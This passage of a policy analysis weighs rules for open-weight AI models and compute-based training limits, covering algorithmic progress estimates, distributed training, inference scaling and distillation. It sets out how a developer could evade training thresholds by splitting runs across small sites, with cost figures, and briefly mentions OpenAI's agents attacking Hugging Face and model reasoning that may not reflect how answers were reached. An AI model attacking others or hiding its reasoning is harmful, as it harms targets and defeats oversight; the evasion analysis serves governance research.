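Any rule on publishing weights has to be weighed against the considerable benefits of publishing them. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task and pay only for the computation. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to lower costs and a wish for more control over the technology.

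A developer also can't take an open model away. When Anthropic had to cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a company running Kimi or Qwen on its own servers could have kept working. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that is dangerous.

Open models can help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The Ollama owners who never installed their updates are evidence for his point about speed, but they don't show that defenders would be better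 off without open models.

Most of these benefits don't depend on the newest capabilities. A hospital can summarise its records with last year's model, and a researcher can study how refusals work in a less capable one. This is a reason to delay or prevent the release of the few models with seriously dangerous capabilities rather than ban open weights in general.

### Acting on developers, websites and sellers

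A release rule applies before the copies exist, when the government has only one developer to deal with. Barnett and colleagues consider such a rule technically ready to use. The regulator could require tests before publication and allow release only if the model lacked certain capabilities. Testers would have to assess the model after removing its safeguards, since users can remove them too.

A compute threshold would be a bad way to choose which models to test. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek V4-Pro at about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both are below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and far below California's. Capability tests would cover such models, but they cost more and depend on the testers knowing what to look for.

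The bigger problem is that the developers of the leading open models are in China. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), cumulative downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. An American rule on releasing models would bind OpenAI and Google, but their users could switch to Chinese models. Only an international rule could prevent release, and the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open models.

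A government could instead require websites that distribute weights to remove dangerous models or check who downloads them. This need not involve reviewing many models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that its 200 most popular models made up 49.6% of downloads. Removing a model would stop casual users and would do the most good in the first hours after publication, but people could still get the file from a foreign site such as China's ModelScope or from one another. A list of downloaders would help investigators, but it would include many people who had done nothing wrong and omit everyone who got the file from someone else.

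Liability for harmful use puts no limits on private machines until someone causes harm. Companies have reason to take care if a court can make them pay for damage. A criminal who is anonymous, abroad or penniless has much less to fear, and no court can undo a catastrophe. Investigators could also blame the wrong person. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send work through other people's exposed servers, so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Making the original developer liable would encourage caution before release, but a court may be unable to collect damages from a company in another country.

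Limits on hardware sales would work best against people who need many chips. Someone who wanted to run tens of thousands of automated researchers would have to buy hundreds of H100s, and the law could require the seller to report the order. A limit low enough to stop someone from running a single copy would also affect universities and small businesses. Moving these buyers to cloud services, as Barnett suggests, would take away the privacy that led some of them to buy their own chips. The limit would apply only to new purchases, and it would have to fall each time a dangerous capability became available on a smaller machine.

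## How long a training limit keeps working

A limit on training is easier to enforce than a limit on private copies only while making a dangerous model requires a large site. That advantage is shrinking because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and better networking software lets them spread a run over many small sites. Developers can also get more out of a modest model by running it for longer, or train a small model on a large one's answers.

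### How fast the hardware requirement falls

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and that better methods divide the computation it needs by *r* every year. If the run always lasts the same time, the number of chips falls at the same rate:

chips needed after *t* years = 100,000 ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The table also includes a middle guess of 10, and a rate of 1.5 that one researcher assumes for a world where governments restrict AI research.

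| Yearly gain | 10,000 chips are enough after | 100 chips are enough after | 16 chips are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 17 years | 22 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 8 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years | 3.8 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Satellite searches become unreliable somewhere below 10,000 chips, and the MIRI draft treaty lets anyone operate 16 H100s without monitoring. If the number of chips needed for the run fell 3× a year, governments would have about two years before satellites could no longer reliably find the site, and eight before the run fitted within the unmonitored allowance. If it fell 60× a year, those periods would be seven months and about two years. These figures leave out improvements in chips, which let a smaller building do the same work.

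Barnett distinguishes two problems that algorithmic progress creates for a training limit. The first is that, on monitored clusters, a dangerous model may come to need less computation than the limit allows, so governments have to lower the limit. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to drop to 10<sup>25</sup> after 2.1 years just to keep stopping the same model. The second is that the run eventually fits on clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the limit doesn't solve this. Even a government that confiscates chips can't make researchers forget a method, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

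### Where the estimates come from

Researchers estimate the yearly gain by looking at models already released. One approach is to pick a score on a test, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that combines many tests. The slope varied with the score chosen, and the median was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the scores the researcher trusted most was 60×, which means the compute needed halves every two months.

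The alternative is to fit an equation relating compute, performance and release date to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this for models from 2012 to 2023 and found a gain of about 3× a year in pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes two similar estimates, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× and a figure of about 3× that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

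| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3× |
| Amodei | A personal guess in 2025 | 4× |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI | All training, a best guess in 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× |
| MIRI | Forecast for the year after its study | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) |

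Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 3× figure covers only pre-training and uses data that ends in 2023, before reasoning models. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and measures *catch-up* progress, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Those developers can learn from the leader's published methods and from its model's answers. A catch-up rate suits a government worried about more people making a model like today's best, but it is a less certain guide to progress toward a dangerous model that nobody has made yet.

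There is also little data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year, and notes that fitting a line to a handful of models can give absurd results such as 30,000×. Estimates derived from equations depend on their assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower. A commenter on MIRI's post thought the 60× figure was too high because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and test questions leak into the training data.

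Ho checks the rough size of the effect with a simple comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. That implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The difference would be hard to explain without any progress, but it is little help in judging whether 10× or 60× is closer to the truth.

The cause of the gains matters to regulators as much as their rate. Ho cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the best methods help large runs more than small ones, a limit on the size of runs also keeps developers from getting the full benefit of new methods, and the table above is too pessimistic.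 But the experiment only went up to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so its conclusions about frontier models extrapolate to runs 100,000 times larger.

Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the gain, because developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. People can copy this data, so someone who obtained a developer's training set would get that part of the improvement at once, without doing any research.

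### What a ban on research might change

Scher estimates informally that under the MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research, criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and nobody knows how much progress the remaining effort would make.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, Rahman (2026) assumes that training methods would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. He chose this figure after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty. At that rate, the model in the example would need 10,000 chips after 5.7 years instead of 2.1 years. The difference is large enough to decide whether a ten-year agreement is realistic, but no one has tested the 50% assumption.

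Small experiments would be the hardest part of the ban to enforce. Scher cites an earlier study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But many ideas that work at that size fail in larger models, so a secret group would have to run bigger tests to find out which ones were worth using, and bigger tests are easier to detect. The number of people to watch is also manageable for now, at thousands or tens of thousands. If AI systems took over the research, inspectors would have to find copies of software instead.

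Slower progress would also help violators in one way, because it removes a reason to finish quickly. A developer today should not let a run last too long, since a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

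The growth rates are continuous ones, so a gain of 3× a year counts as the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. At present rates the answer is about four and a half months. With Rahman's assumptions for the treaty, it is 740 days. A violator could then use far fewer chips:

- Increase in run length: 740 ÷ 137 days = 5.4.
- Chips needed: 100,000 ÷ 5.4 = about 18,500.

This saves as much hardware as a year and a half of progress at 3× a year. But the violator would have to keep the secret for two years, which gives informants and inspectors five times as long to expose it.

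### Spreading a run over many small sites

Better methods reduce the total computation that training needs. Distributed training leaves the total the same or raises it, but divides it among sites that may each be too small to notice. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the hardware. Policy debates often confuse the two. Both rely on infrequent, compressed updates between sites.

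The runs completed so far are small compared with frontier runs. The compute totals for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B are estimates that assume six FLOP per weight per training token.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 20 participants with eight B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
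| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 48 A100 chips |

Covenant-72B used the most total computation, about a thousandth of Grok 4's and less than half the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a standard model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024. Each participant had a full server of Nvidia's newer chips, which is more than an amateur would typically have.

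Pluralis-8B is closer to what a regulator might fear, because ordinary people's graphics cards did most of the computing. According to *Agora* (2026), the run lasted 40 days, contributors joined and left throughout, and it was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s. Orion-100B had more weights than either of the other two models but was trained on very little text. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the run as a test of the system and says the company stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At the 9,000 tokens per second he reports, the same network would need almost six years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

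Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020, against 5× for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at its peak, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

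A government or rich company that wanted to evade a limit would not depend on volunteers. Rahman simulated what it would cost such a developer to pass each threshold in two years while keeping every site within the unmonitored allowance:

- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's ban: $1.6 million of hardware.
- 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the European threshold: $31 million.
- 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's threshold: $3.8 billion.

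The cost rises more than a hundredfold in the last step because coordination wastes more computation as the number of sites grows. Rahman also estimates that the 10<sup>26</sup> run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned central run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Thresholds at the frontier therefore resist this kind of evasion fairly well, but low ones don't. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, so its highest figures are the least certain.

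In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to its draft. Governments would have to register and monitor any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, whatever its speed. MIRI expects this to nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and to require five times as many sites. The eight-chip servers used for Covenant-72B would fall under the new rule because each has about 1,440 gigabytes.

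Rahman thinks the most effective ways to find such a network are chip registers, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence and police work. A register is especially useful because a divided run wastes computation and so needs more chips in total. If chips had to report their location, it would be a warning if many of them stopped reporting. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic or capping its speed, because the updates are small and encrypted, and officials could not audit every broadband customer.

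MIRI also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that technicians visiting them would be bound to talk. This is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, but it does not apply to a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. In Rahman's simulation, a run of that size takes two permitted sites, and it could involve a handful of people. The memory limit does not help there either, because 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes.

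### Getting more from a permitted model

A developer might also stay below the limit during training and make up the difference by using more computation when the model runs (inference). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites estimates that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

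Such an increase would be far too expensive for every request, but a user could afford it for a few important ones. Ord accepts that the gains from further computation usually level off. He expects the most capable models to still need a lot of training, and he would keep the thresholds. He suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have prepared for long reasoning, or testing models with a large amount of inference computation.

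Ruiloba Portilla, a MIRI fellow, replied in August 2026 with *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which compared test scores with the number of tokens each model had used. In every half-year of data, the gains from using more tokens flattened, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the scores that models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP reached with 111,300.

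He summarises the exchange as about 25 times as much inference for every tenfold saving in training. The two token counts give a ratio of only 14. Either way, his exchange rate does not contradict Ord's example, in which training falls by a factor of 1,000, or three tenfold savings:

- With a ratio of 14: 14<sup>3</sup> = about 2,700 times as much inference.
- With a ratio of 25: 25<sup>3</sup> = about 15,600 times.

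Ord's 10,000 lies between them. The main disagreement is whether a small model can keep improving for that long before it levels off. Current data supports Ruiloba Portilla, but he also found that the number of tokens models can benefit from has generally been rising. The result also depends on the task. He compared OpenAI's two open-weight models, the larger of which had nine times as much training. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On a test of using software tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

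*The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises the same concern about thresholds as Ord and adds a problem that exists however far the gains extend. Regulators and developers test a model before release with a fixed amount of inference. If a customer later lets it reason for much longer, the test results no longer describe the model as the customer uses it. The paper proposes testing with several amounts of inference and keeping logs of the model's reasoning in regulated uses. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer, which limits what the logs can prove.

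### When heavy use gives the user away

If dangerous abilities take a lot of inference, some people who hold a copy of a model pose less of a threat. Ord points out that stolen or downloaded weights lose much of their value when whoever has them must still pay for the computation. A developer could also run fewer copies on its chips. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, the developer can use the new model for only 1% as many tasks.

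The effect is largest on automated research. The earlier estimate of 960 H100s for 30,000 artificial researchers assumed ordinary amounts of reasoning. With 100 times as much computation for each:

- Chips: 960 × 100 = 96,000 H100s.
- Power, at one kilowatt each: about 96 megawatts instead of one.

The project grows from something that looks like a supermarket to a site that satellites can find, as Barnett hoped.

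Someone who needs a single answer is much less affected. A task that takes two servers one minute would take them an hour and 40 minutes with 100 times the computation, and a week with 10,000 times, which a terrorist planning an attack could wait. Ord therefore expects heavy inference to reduce the danger from stolen models in general but increase it for a few tasks, such as obtaining information about biological weapons, because more models could reach the level those tasks require.

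A large fleet is also easier to split up than a training cluster, so the 96,000 chips could sit in 96 one-megawatt buildings. *Beyond Training* notes that many deployments, each too small to detect, may together rival a frontier service. It describes networks that divide even a single request among machines in different places. The operator would still have to obtain 96,000 chips, so a chip register would reveal a fleet that satellites had missed.

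Falling costs may shorten this protection. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. If hardware needs fell as fast as the median cost, a hundredfold hardware requirement would disappear in about 13 months.

### Using inference to train the next model

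Ord's other case concerns computation that developers spend on inference during training. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go without human examples:

1. A neural network looks at the board and suggests moves at once.
2. The program calls the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which makes its play much stronger but slower.
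3. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves that the slow search would choose.
4. The improved network guides a new and stronger search, and the cycle repeats.

Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its network played at a professional level without search. A language model might improve in a similar way, by reasoning at length about many problems and then learning to give the same answers directly. Ord is unsure that this would work, because most uses of language lack the clear winners that Go has, and because the cycle might level off quickly or need a larger model each time.

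Ruiloba Portilla finds this case harder to dismiss than the one about deployment. Developers are making models smaller for the amount of training they receive, which makes them cheap to run, and the price of generating good reasoning is falling fast. He stresses that these are only preconditions for such a cycle, and that he cannot tell from his data whether any company is running one.

Whether a training limit covers inference used to produce training text depends on what the limit counts. European law counts such inference, but Ord points out that its duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the European market. A company could go through many cycles of generating text and training on it in private while outsiders knew only its older products. Ord wants companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do. The MIRI draft counts self-play but leaves out the writing of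 training text, so a developer could argue that the cycle falls under the latter.

Reinforcement learning is also easy to divide among machines. When the company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. More than 800 machines took part over the internet. A developer could update the weights in one place and spread the rest of the work across many sites.

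### Copying a larger model

DistilBERT, an early model made by distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it copied, its *teacher*, with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Applied to Grok 4, the same share would be:

- 3% of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> = 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The copy, or *student*, would be well below the thresholds in California and New York. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and a frontier student would probably keep less of its teacher's ability on difficult tasks. Still, a threshold that counts only the student's own training leaves out the very large run that much of its ability came from.

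Counting the text that the teacher writes, as the European rules do, changes little. If a teacher that uses 32 billion weights at a time wrote 52 billion tokens, the calculation would be:

- Writing the text: 2 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

A student model's training total leaves out the computation used to train its teacher. Including it would overburden small developers, just as counting the original model's computation would for fine-tuned models. Testing what the student can do avoids this problem, but can only be done after the student has been trained.

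Unlike the other developments, distillation needs an existing model to learn from. If a ban prevents anyone from training a more dangerous model, there will be none to distil. The ban does less to stop other developers from approaching the existing frontier, since they can distil models that are already running. Distillation may also account for part of the rapid catch-up that MIRI measured. If so, followers would progress more slowly if they lost access to the answers of the leaders' models.

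Providers who block copiers' fake accounts therefore also help protect a training limit. But they can't stop copiers from using an open-weight model as the teacher, because anyone who has the weights can generate as much training text as their own chips allow.
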